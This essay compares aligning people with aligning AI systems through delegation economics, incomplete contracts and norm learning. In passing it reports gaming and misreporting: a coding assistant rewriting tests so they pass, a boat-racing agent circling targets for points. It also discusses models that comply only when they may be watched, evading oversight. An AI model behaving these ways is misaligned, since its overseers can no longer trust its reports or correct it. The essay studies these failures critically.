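# Human value alignment and AI value alignment: are they the same problem?

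## What it means to align a person and to align a machine

Alignment, as the term is used in artificial intelligence (AI) research, is a relation between an agent and a target. The agent is whatever acts, such as a person, a company or a software system. The target is what the agent's aims or conduct should agree with, such as an instruction, somebody's interests or a community's norms. An agent can be partly aligned, agreeing with its target on most days but not on others. AI alignment is the work of bringing an AI system's aims or conduct into agreement with a target that people choose. Human alignment is the corresponding work on people, which parents, employers, legislators and preachers were doing long before it had that name.

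Alignment is a relation, so Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask anyone who calls a system aligned to specify what has to agree and which properties it has to agree with. The same applies to people. An employee who is loyal to her firm may cheat the tax office on its behalf, so we can't say whether she is aligned without specifying what she is aligned with.

The word "agent" also needs a definition that covers both people and machines. In *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on AI governance, Korinek and Balwit (2022) count an entity as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it by its goals, a test they admit is shallow. A pedestrian walking straight up to a crossing passes because a driver can predict her movements better by guessing where she wants to go than by studying how her legs move. A rock almost never passes, and a robot passes while it works but not once it is scrapped.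 The test lets us use the same word for people and machines, but it leaves open whether anything inside the machine resembles a person's aims.

### One request and six targets

Korinek and Balwit list six candidate targets for alignment, which they credit to the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. They use an example to show how an instruction can differ from the intention behind it. Tim is getting ready to go out at 11 p.m. and asks his smartphone assistant to call "Jon", meaning his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". The assistant calls Tim's boss and wakes him up. A human assistant would know that nobody calls a work contact at that hour and would call the brother.

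The example is dated, since a present-day language model with access to the clock and the contact list would probably pick the brother. Better comprehension can therefore close much of the gap between an instruction and the intention behind it. It helps less with the rest of the list, as a few invented additions to Tim's evening show.

| Target | What the assistant tries to do | In Tim's case | Where the target falls short |
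|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Carry out the words | Dial the entry that best matches "Jon" | The words can miss what he wanted |
| Intentions | Do what he meant | Dial his brother | He can mean something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Do what his past behaviour shows he prefers | Dial his brother now and again at 3 a.m., as he usually does | Habits include bad ones, and one pattern of behaviour fits many different preferences |
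| Informed preferences | Do what he would want if he reasoned well and knew the facts | Send a text, because his brother starts work at five | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | Do what is good for him | Suggest a night in, because he has been drinking too much | His good may come at another person's cost |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, by his own or his society's standard | Leave the brother in peace, because he has asked for no calls after ten | People disagree about the standard |

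Both assistants face all six options. The human one will most likely act on Tim's intention and add a remark ("isn't he on the early shift?"), and few employers would want her to go further and hide the phone. She switches between the options depending on the situation, though nobody ever told her exactly when to. The developer of an AI assistant has to build the same judgement into a system in advance, for a great many users, most of whom the developer will never meet.

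Even the last row of the table groups several different things together. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), which reviews 281 papers on aligning language systems with society, separates values from moral judgments and from norms that a community enforces. For example, a person can value honesty, judge a particular white lie harmless, and live in a community where the norm is to tell it.

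### The human cases and the machine cases

Human alignment covers at least three pairings of agent and target. In one, the target is a person's own considered values. In the essay *Alignment versus AI Alignment*, Alex Flint gives the example of someone who wants to use less electricity, so he practices walking in and out of rooms until he habitually switches off the lights as he leaves. He may keep the habit in every house he lives in, whereas a motion sensor works only where it is installed. Flint also describes how such self-training can go wrong. A habit of hard work brings praise and responsibility, which strengthen the habit, and after some years it no longer serves the person's original purpose.

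Alignment can also mean pursuing what somebody else wants, as a lawyer does for her client or a babysitter does for the parents. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent, and they have a large theory of what happens when the two want different things.

The remaining target is the norms of a community. According to *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, societies achieve alignment by settling which behaviour is acceptable, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences. They do this through formal and informal institutions, and then bring conduct into line with what was settled. A driver who thinks the speed limit is silly but keeps to it meets this target. The three pairings can also conflict. For example, a whistle-blower may act on her own values and her society's norms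 by failing her employer.

For machines, Korinek and Balwit mainly distinguish between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on others. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two is externalities, the effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them.

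Two of their examples involve the same machine. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise the time people spend on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system was too narrow to capture what he cared about. If he doesn't mind, the system has done exactly what he wanted, and social alignment has failed. An engineer who inspected only the model could not tell which failure had occurred. In another example, Ted wants to avoid bias in a hiring program, so he leaves race out of its data, but the program picks up the bias from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, though it also harms people besides Ted.

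Direct alignment would amount to social alignment if the operator cared about everyone else's welfare as much as her own and knew what everyone wanted. Korinek and Balwit treat this as a benchmark and doubt that anyone meets it. They require only that a system not contradict the choices on which society generally agrees, since people disagree about too much for it to satisfy everyone on every point. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) divide society into individuals and families, organisations, nations and the world, and argue that agreement at one level can coexist with serious conflict at another. For example, a feed that ranks posts by engagement may serve a company's shareholders well but its users badly.

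Direct alignment resembles the employee's case, and social alignment resembles the citizen's. The person who tries to live up to her own values has no machine counterpart, because both of Korinek and Balwit's kinds of alignment are to someone else's goals, not the system's own.

### How people and models come into line

Aligning a person starts in childhood with socialisation, the process by which people take on a community's norms through example, reward and sanction. Children take part eagerly. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on norms in language models, cites experiments on over-imitation, in which children copy even the useless steps of a demonstration, often because they think that is how the thing is done. Later, incentives such as wages, promotions and the threat of dismissal can steer someone whose aims differ from her employer's without changing those aims. Law does something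 similar for strangers, through written rules, public hearings and binding judgments. Persuasion tries to change the aims themselves. Korinek and Balwit use a term from computing for this, remarking that parents, managers, military leaders and religions all try to "reprogram" people.

Developers of current language models first train a network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, from which it learns a great deal about what people praise, condemn and excuse. In the next stage, preference training, people compare outputs, and the developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those comparisons. They then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also use written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges outputs against a list of principles, and its judgments replace some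 of the human ratings. *Reading the Room* faults such methods for requiring developers to pick one fixed target and store it in the training data, while the norms of real communities keep changing.

### Having a value and behaving as if one had it

Having a value, in the ordinary sense, means acting on it even when nobody is watching and when breaking it would be to one's advantage. A record of good conduct under observation is therefore only partial evidence that someone has the value. A cashier who has never taken money from the till may be honest or may have noticed the camera, and the till's records would be the same in either case.

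Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, apply this worry to AI training. Reinforcement learning, the technique behind much preference training, adjusts a system according to scores for its behaviour, so all the training data consist of behaviour that something scored. A system that complies only when it might be observed fits those data exactly as well as one that always complies. Scoring unobserved behaviour would separate the two, but it is impossible because scoring behaviour requires observing it. Covert observation would catch a system that misjudges when it is being observed, but not one that judges correctly. The argument shows only that the training data cannot establish which kind of system training has produced. Deciding between them would take another kind of evidence, or an argument about which kind training tends to produce. Baum and colleagues offer one such argument,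 that developers who keep training against the failures they detect select for systems that pass their checks.

A follow-up, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), adds a problem that would remain even if every violation were detected. If training teaches an AI to treat breaking a norm as a penalty to weigh against gains, it will break the norm when the gain is large enough. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, find the same pattern in a mathematical model of agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule. An agent that weighs the two at fixed weights becomes almost certain to choose the task once the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward that choice. People may also break a norm for a large enough gain, but Brennan and colleagues note that norms in people can become lasting dispositions that nobody recalculates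 on each occasion.

Some philosophers would say that there is no difference between having beliefs and desires and seeming to have them, if one looks at enough behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two such positions. Dispositionalists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its whole set of behavioural dispositions is that of a being which acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that it is enough if those beliefs and desires make good sense of its behaviour as rational. Even a philosopher with no interest in hidden inner states can still ask whether the cashier's honesty is real, because her dispositions include what she would do with the camera off.

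Opinion about present models is divided. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that many philosophers now take seriously the idea of attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to existing systems. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and concludes that large language models have an intrinsic value system which researchers can measure. Its evidence is that the values models express show regularity, but the till's records show regularity too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the middle position that models acquire implicit values from the way people use them but have no sentience and no motivation to deceive or harm anyone.

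Consequentialists think we should judge acts and policies by how good their consequences are. A consequentialist who cared only about a machine's effects on others would be content with a machine that merely behaved as if it had good values, provided it did so in every situation that ever arose. Baum and colleagues direct their argument at that condition.

### The comparison since 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered people and machines together in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that the makers of machines too fast for anyone to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.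 Wiener also stated a general principle that could apply to people as well as machines: when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose, and communication about that purpose is incomplete, the results will be poor.

In the same article, Wiener compares the intelligent machine to a slave. The owner wants the slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He suspected that many Greek philosophers enslaved in Roman households had ended up controlling their masters. This problem differs from that of the bottle factory, which has no wishes of its own and whose owner failed to say what he wanted. A slave may understand his owner's wishes perfectly well and still have different aims.

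In 1976 the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt used "alignment" for the fit between what people do and what their culture expects, and they studied the apologies, excuses and disclaimers people use to repair a bad fit. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argues that this is exactly what AI researchers now mean by the word. That seems a little overstated, since Stokes and Hewitt were mostly interested in how people use talk to repair a breach, whereas AI developers hope to prevent one. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, and Language Log found no sign that its early users had the sociologists in mind.

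Later writers have drawn different lessons from the comparison. *Alignment is social* says the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies is getting self-interested people to act for the good of others, and draws on that challenge for advice about AI. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) also starts from the fact that people are not aligned with one another, but concludes that it will be very hard to align a machine with "humans in general".

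The first question is whether aligning a person and aligning a machine are one problem or two with the same name, and whether anyone could align machines without first solving the problem of aligning people. The second is whether success at either would make the world better, judged by its consequences. The third is whether alignment is a well-defined problem that is still open. Some critics find it too vague to study, and others think that people, or today's models, are already mostly aligned.

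## The argument from delegation that both are one problem

The best argument that aligning people and aligning machines are one problem starts from delegation and has four steps.

1. When a principal delegates a task to an agent, a problem can arise if their aims diverge or if one of them has information that the other lacks.
2. Employers and voters delegate under these conditions, and so do the developers and users of AI systems.
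3. The problem comes from these conditions, whatever the agent is made of.
4. So AI alignment is one case of a general problem that people already have with one another.

Economists call the general problem of delegation the principal-agent problem. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives everyday examples. Shareholders want dividends, but the chief executive may spend the profits on executive bonuses. Voters choose a party for its platform, and the party drops the platform once it is in office. Someone selling a house wants the best price, while her estate agent wants a quick sale. LaCroix thinks AI alignment is another example and calls the relation "not an analogy but identity", at least in formal structure.

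The argument depends mostly on step 3. Economists describe an agent by its goals, abilities and knowledge, and a machine can fit that description as well as a person can, so whatever follows from the description holds for both. But the description leaves a lot out, and the remedies economists recommend may depend on what it omits.

### How delegation goes wrong

Divergent aims cause trouble only when the agent also knows something the principal doesn't. Suppose you hire a decorator who would rather be at home. If you can watch him all day, recognise good work, and prove bad work in court, you can pay him for good work only, and his lack of enthusiasm won't affect the result. LaCroix takes the general result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort: if the agent has no private information, the principal can offer a contract under which the agent does exactly what the principal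 would have done herself.

A principal and an agent can fail even when they share the same aim. In one of LaCroix's examples, the principal picks a number and both players win a prize if the agent guesses it. Both want the agent to guess correctly, but they will usually lose because the agent doesn't know the number. LaCroix concludes that in the economists' model unequal information causes the problem and divergent aims only make it worse, though he grants that the model is an idealisation.

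With hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, the principal can't see what the agent does. A customer who orders groceries online can't watch the grocer pick the lettuce, and the grocer would like to get rid of the old heads. Similarly, a programmer who leaves a coding assistant to repair a failing program overnight doesn't watch it work. If all the tests pass in the morning, the assistant may have repaired the program or rewritten the tests.

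With hidden information, or adverse selection, the principal hands over the task without knowing what sort of agent she is dealing with. A job applicant knows how skilled she is, but the hiring committee doesn't. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model can read its test results but can't tell how well it will do on patients unlike those in the training data.

The applicant has the information that the committee lacks, but possibly nobody, including the developer, has it about the model. This difference affects the remedy, because economists often try to get the agent to reveal what she knows. For example, an employer can offer a higher wage to people with a degree, and if weak candidates find a degree much harder to get, only strong candidates will bother. This works only if candidates know whether they are strong or weak.

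Non-verifiability means that principal and agent may both know what happened, but neither can prove it to an outsider. A mother and a nanny may both know that the nanny spoke sharply to the child, though no tribunal could establish it. An editor can see that a model's summary of a strike favours management, but she can't prove it to the company that sold her the model, because they have no agreed measure of neutrality.

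### LaCroix's definition and its three axes

LaCroix (2026) builds on these ideas to define the value alignment problem in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. On this definition, a problem can arise when a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent and either the agent's objective function (the formula it is built to optimise) does not match the principal's true objective, or the two have unequal information, or both. LaCroix calls the definition structural because it describes the situations in which misalignment arises and leaves open which values are right.

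LaCroix uses this to derive three axes along which a system can be more or less aligned. The objectives axis concerns how well the formula captures what the principal really wants. The information axis concerns how far people can observe, understand and check the system. The principals axis concerns whose aims count, since developers, users and bystanders may want different things.

LaCroix illustrates the axes with predictive policing, in which software directs police patrols. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can measure future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests, which mostly record where the police have been. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the software sends more officers there, who make still more arrests. This is a failure of objectives, but the other axes are involved too, because residents can't inspect the software and the people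 it affects most have the least power to correct it.

LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that improving one doesn't guarantee improving another. Even if a city obtained true figures for crime, its residents still couldn't see why a patrol had come to their street, and they wouldn't have chosen the aim. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering. Review boards and liability rules would address objectives, audits and incident reports would address information, and public consultation would address principals.

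The policing example supports the argument from delegation more strongly than LaCroix points out. A police chief who used no software but promoted officers by their arrest numbers would create much the same feedback loop. The same reforms would also help, since outsiders could audit the chief's figures and residents could demand a say in his targets.

However, the 2026 paper also concedes a difference between the two problems, which the claim that they are identical seemed to rule out. In the economists' model, divergent aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a problem. LaCroix says that in the AI case, a wrong objective can cause one by itself. This seems to be because a principal with full information can use a contract to correct a badly motivated employee. A machine's objective function already serves as the contract, so if it is wrong, nothing else can correct it.

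This difference is smaller than it looks, because the wrong function also results from missing information, in this case on the principal's side. A developer who knew every situation the system would meet, and what she wanted in each, would have written the right function. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem for decades under the name of incomplete contracting.

### The reward function as an incomplete contract

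A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that almost no real contract comes close. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" has gaps, since neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

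A reward function, the formula that gives a learning system its score, does the same job as the payment terms and has similar gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling a few targets without finishing the race.

The gaps also have similar causes. Nobody can think of every situation in advance, and covering the rare ones takes more in lawyers' fees or engineers' time than seems worthwhile. Some requirements are hard to specify. A court can't verify "cheerful service", and designers may know of no training method that could teach it. Sometimes the parties to a contract leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later, and a designer who plans to revise the reward after release does the same. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard a misspecified reward as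 routine and largely unavoidable, not as a sign of careless work.

People can work under incomplete contracts because implied terms fill the gaps. Suppose you pay a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock it over. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the worker treats her contract as containing an implied term against breaking things, which several institutions support.

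- Courts interpret unclear terms, decide what the contract implied, and can make her pay for the vase.
- Norms let her predict what people around her will condemn, and those people can stop hiring her or tell others about it.
- Conscience makes her feel guilty or ashamed even if nobody finds out who broke it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an aligned robot needs the worker's ability to predict what the community would condemn in each case. They don't think a designer could fill the gap just by adding a rule about vases. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and time is short, the worker should probably let the vase break. If the patients believe that breaking this vase will anger the gods, perhaps she shouldn't.

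Machines have become much better at this since 2018. A robot that ran on a present-day language model would probably avoid the vase, because its training text says a lot about how people feel about breaking things. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also want the system to count the community's disapproval against an action. They find it hard to see how fines and lost reputation would apply to AI, and have more hope for a counterpart to conscience, a loss that the system assigns to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful. This would help, but the system might still take such an action if the gain were large enough to outweigh the loss, which was the worry in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*.

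In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers adapt the methods judges use to apply old rules to new facts, so that a model can apply a vague written principle to a case its drafters never considered. They also suggest aligning AI systems with the law itself, partly because legislatures make law in public, whereas companies write their own model specifications. They call the law a lower bound on good conduct, which seems right, since plenty of legal behaviour is still bad.

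### Ten hours for a teacher or a model

A small example shows how an incomplete reward causes harm. A teacher has ten hours a week with a class. She spends *a* hours on test practice, which the school can measure through scores, and *b* hours teaching the pupils to think for themselves, which it can't measure. Let the true value of her week be the square root of *ab*, so that each activity is worth little without some of the other. Now suppose a tutoring model has the same ten hours with the class, and its developer trains it only on test scores.

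| Test practice (*a*) | Thinking (*b*) | What the school rewards | True value (√*ab*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the school pays only for *a* and the teacher cares only about pay, she spends all ten hours on *a* and none on *b*, and her week is worth nothing. The model ends up with the same split even without a desire for pay, because training strengthens whatever raised the scores, and in this example moving an hour from *b* to *a* always raises them.

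The first row shows why the school might find out late. If the teacher starts with two hours of practice and eight of thinking, the bonus at first leads her to move three hours from thinking to practice, which raises the true value from 4 to 5. A short trial would make the scheme look like a success.

The standard economic treatment of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their model explains why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. A bonus on one task draws effort away from the others, so it may be better to pay no bonus at all. In a lecture that MIT Sloan reported, Holmström used teachers as his example and said a fixed salary would lead to more balanced effort. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes another remedy from the same work,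 which is to split the job so that the school pays one teacher a bonus for mathematics scores and another a salary for the work that is hard to measure.

A fixed salary helps only if the teacher has some reason of her own to teach well. Suppose she counts each unit of true value as one point, and the school adds a bonus of *k* points for each hour of test practice. She then chooses *a* to maximise *ka* + √(*a*(10 − *a*)), and the true value is 5/√(1 + *k*²). Without a bonus she splits her time equally and produces 5. A bonus of 3/4 moves her to eight hours of test practice and lowers the value to 4, and a bonus of 4/3 moves her to nine hours and lowers it to 3. No finite bonus moves her to ten hours, because when *b* is tiny, a few more minutes of it are worth more to her than the bonus she loses. The true value falls to zero only if the agent gives it no weight.

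### The theorem on what an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about such agents. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. She gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of these attributes, and this objective is the robot's only connection to what she wants.

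They first show that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final. The teacher's split of ten hours and zero is an example of the same result. They assume that the robot's score always rises with the attributes in its objective, but they assume nothing about how the robot searches for a better state.

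Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that an attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push the person's overall utility below any given level. The first is mathematical compactness, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction produces a world that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

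The teacher example does not meet the second condition, because nobody can teach for fewer than zero hours. If the teacher could also do damage, such as making the pupils hate reading, her week could be worth much less than nothing. The harm an incomplete objective can do therefore depends partly on how low the omitted attributes can go, and a person with enough power could also push them very low.

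The theorem applies only partly to people, though, because it assumes an agent with no interest in anything outside its objective, and few employees are like that. A teacher with even a modest concern for her pupils stops short of the worst outcome. The theorem also assumes that the principal never changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement up to a point, provided that the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not prevent the revision. A head teacher who reviews the bonus scheme every term uses the same remedy.

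Preference training, which takes the reward from people's choices, doesn't always avoid the omission. Parents who compare recordings of lessons may prefer those with a lot of test practice because they think practice leads to something else they want, and a system trained on their choices may treat practice as good in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to severe misalignment in one small constructed example, but the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

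### Whether a machine's values are merely programmed

LaCroix's 2026 paper makes one distinction between human and artificial agents. Human agents have inherent values, which can conflict with the principal's from the start. An artificial agent's "values" are not inherent but are objective functions that people program, so conflict arises only because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

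Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar observation, with a qualification. In principle, a designer and her system share a goal because she sets it. But once the system runs on a reward that differs from what she wants, each does better by its own standard if it acts against the other, as an employer and an employee might.

LaCroix's description fits the boat-racing system well, since its developers chose the points and the points were all it pursued. It fits a language model less well, because developers program the formula that scores the model's outputs but not the dispositions that emerge in training. If a model's values are simply its objective function, then after its first stage of training, a model values predicting the next word, and a user can learn very little from that about how it will treat her.

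LaCroix accepts that a system with a well-specified objective may still behave badly in unfamiliar conditions, but he counts this as a failure of information because people could not see what the system had learned. One could equally say that the system had acquired an aim nobody gave it. Both descriptions may fit the same system, but the second makes it look more like an employee.

Whether a machine's values count as inherent also depends on who is delegating to it. A firm that rents a language model gets an agent whose dispositions were in place before the firm gave it any instructions, as a new employee's are. LaCroix's distinction therefore mostly disappears for the firm, but it remains, at least in part, for the developer. The developer chose the training data and can retrain the model, which no employer can do with an employee.

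LaCroix's claim is more plausible if it is about interests. An employee has interests outside her job, and she will still need to pay the rent if her contract ends. A model, by contrast, may be disposed to flatter its users without gaining anything from it. Whether any AI system has interests is disputed, whereas employers can assume that their staff do when they offer them a wage.

### Whether the same problem has the same remedies

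LaCroix himself warned in 2022 that structural identity does not imply identical solutions. The usual remedies for human agents bear this out.

| Remedy | Why it works on a person | What happens with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | She has other reasons to do the job well | A constant reward teaches it nothing, so it keeps whatever dispositions it had |
| Selling her the business | She keeps the profits, so she wants them to be high | The developer would have to supply the principal's true objective, which nobody can write down |
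| Fines, dismissal and loss of reputation | She wants money, work and a good name | They deter it only if it already has something to lose |
| Splitting the job | The measured task no longer competes for her time | One model can write and another can check, unless both share a fault |
| Audits and limited authority | They expose or prevent harm whatever she wants | They work in much the same way, as long as the auditors can understand what they find |

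Selling the business also fails, although in economic theory it can be the best solution. An owner bears the full consequences of her decisions, so nobody has to spell out what she should do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret the machine version as giving the system more of the information that its owner cares about. For example, a photo-tagging system might receive rewards for the social network's growth, advertising revenue and treatment in the press, as well as for correct tags. This would probably catch an offensive label sooner. But the longer list of rewards is still a proxy, so the theorem on omitted attributes still applies.

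Wages, fines and profit shares give the agent a reason to behave well, so they presuppose that the agent has interests. Audits, limits on authority and the division of labour expose harm or make it harder to do, and they transfer to machines much better. The argument from delegation is therefore right that the two problems arise in the same way, but only partly right that they can be fixed in the same way.

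In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes carrying incentives over as well, by building them into the AI system. Chai compares preference training to a city with no property rights, where police must correct every offence one by one. The alternative is a system of separate modules that compete for computing resources. If one module helps to make up a fact, the module that stores knowledge detects the contradiction, and the offending module receives fewer resources in later rounds. The system thus penalizes fabrication, much as a city with enforceable property rights penalizes theft. People would still design the modules, set the terms of competition and watch for drift.

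Chai's design only requires the system to favour strategies that lose fewer resources. The modules need no feelings about the loss, so this sort of incentive might work on systems without interests. But Chai reports no experiments and relies largely on his own companion papers. He also admits that the modules could settle on bland answers that lose few resources and help nobody, and that the design can't determine which values to build in. A city's property rights are limited in the same way, since they penalise theft but don't determine what is worth owning.

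Even if a machine needed no incentives, its sponsor would still have to align the people who build it. LaCroix notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the control of a future superintelligence into two principal-agent problems. The first is between the project's sponsor and its developers, and ordinary management techniques apply to it. The second is between the project and the system it builds, and Bostrom thought it would require new techniques. A sponsor who solved only the second problem could end up with a system that did exactly what a dishonest developer wanted.

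## How people and machines acquire values, and how each can go wrong

By the time an employer interviews a candidate, parents, teachers and friends have spent about twenty years shaping what she cares about. The developer of a language model has to do this itself, in roughly a year. In *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Baldi and Segerie compare the two processes layer by layer. They pair genes with architecture, parents with human feedback, short lists of principles with constitutional AI, mutual monitoring with agents that watch other agents, law with AI law, and police with off switches. The article doesn't test these parallels, so each needs its own evidence.

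### From inherited dispositions to reflection

Baldi and Segerie hold that evolution gave people an innate moral sense, including empathy and an aversion to harming others. The machine counterpart would be an architecture with moral dispositions built in, which they call an open problem. The parallel is therefore a proposal for research and doesn't describe how developers currently build models.

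Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, resembles a child's imitation more than her genetic inheritance. A child copies the people she lives with, and they react when she does. A model learns to predict text written by millions of strangers, who don't react, and it has to predict a swindler's next sentence as well as a nurse's. Both absorb a great deal about how people behave before anyone corrects them, but the child gets much more help in working out which behaviour to adopt.

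People and machines acquire values most similarly through correction. Parents reward and punish, and preference training adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly, so in both cases approval changes later behaviour. Baldi and Segerie note that developers control training data far more finely than parents control a child's experiences. Developers can also give clearer feedback. As *Reading the Room* points out, human groups often punish someone who breaks a norm with silence or exclusion, which doesn't tell her what she did wrong, whereas preference training compares one output directly with another.

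Baldi and Segerie compare constitutional AI, which uses written principles, to the Ten Commandments. They say that the principles usually sit in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, although Anthropic's original method used them during training. A rule in a prompt is like a notice on an office wall, while training is meant to make a rule more like a maxim that a child has heard so often that she follows it without thinking. Neither method guarantees that the model has internalised the rule. Brennan and colleagues count a rule as a real prohibition only if the model never takes the forbidden action, whatever instructions it receives.

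Self-criticism is probably the weakest of the parallels between people and models. An adult can ask whether the maxims she grew up with are any good, and drop some of them. A model under constitutional training criticises its own outputs, but it checks them against a list of principles that the developers wrote and that its criticism doesn't change. It could write a good essay against one of those principles and still be trained under it.

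Developers train a base model and then align it, whereas Baldi and Segerie say that in people, training and alignment are interwoven throughout development. For example, a toddler learns that biting hurts people while she is still learning to talk. Baldi and Segerie suggest looking for ways to mix training and alignment in machines too.

### Copying a norm and copying a habit

If models learned norms by imitation as children do, a model that joined an unfamiliar group should pick up the group's rules by watching. *Reading the Room* tests this with 48 invented rules that a model could not have learned from existing text, such as putting a star emoji in every message or writing "drendal" instead of "and".

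Two AI agents that know the rule discuss difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B. When the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The newcomer goes through fifty questions with three rounds of debate on each, mostly watching at first and taking part more over time.

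The newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30% when it had only a memory of its last ten debates. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed to follow the norms in this condition. Results improved when the researchers added a separate component to infer the norm or to edit the newcomer's messages to match the others', but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the model inside the component. With Gemma 4 31B, messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average, against about 35% with two weaker models. These averages are rough because the paper's text and its table give different rates for some individual norms.

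The researchers then gave the background agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to use a lightning-bolt symbol, and individual agents also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The component correctly identified the lightning bolt as required, but treated the other three as required too. Systems that followed the real norm better generally copied more of the pointless habits.

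This resembles children's over-imitation, except that children are selective about it. In a 2016 experiment cited in *Reading the Room*, preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a downside for them. The paper tested whether models would do the same by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents wordy habits, such as opening every answer with a fourteen-line sonnet. A selective learner would have skipped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, by more than half for the systems that used Gemma 4 31B.

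*Reading the Room* concludes that the models kept copying indiscriminately. The fall in performance makes that a reasonable inference, though a tight word limit could by itself lower performance somewhat. The children also did a different task in a different laboratory, and the components ran on models that were small by the standards of late 2026. The experiment does show that copying a community's behaviour and knowing which parts of it the community enforces are separate abilities, and that these models were much better at copying.

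### The dispute over evolution

Some writers on AI risk think evolution is a better comparison for AI training than childhood is. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and loved their children tended to leave more descendants, so those traits spread. Now that contraception exists, many people satisfy the desire for sex and have few children or none. They can learn what selection favoured, but that doesn't make them want a larger family. If the comparison holds, optimising an AI system for a target, even for a very long time, may not produce a system that pursues that target.

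In a related argument, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested in 2022 that AI might take a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. Supporters point out that natural selection slowly built human brains, which then learned much faster than selection could improve them. They expect AI training to produce a similar fast learner inside the model.

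Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. Selection changes genes, which only build a brain that does its own learning. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and the next generation inherits only a slight shift in traits. Human culture let people pass on what they had learned, so abilities that had been lost with each generation could suddenly accumulate. AI training directly adjusts the network that acts and keeps the result, so AI has no comparable gain to make from starting to retain what it learns. Pope therefore thinks learning within a lifetime is the closer comparison. He slightly overstates the contrast, since some other animals also learn from their elders, though people clearly do so on a different scale.

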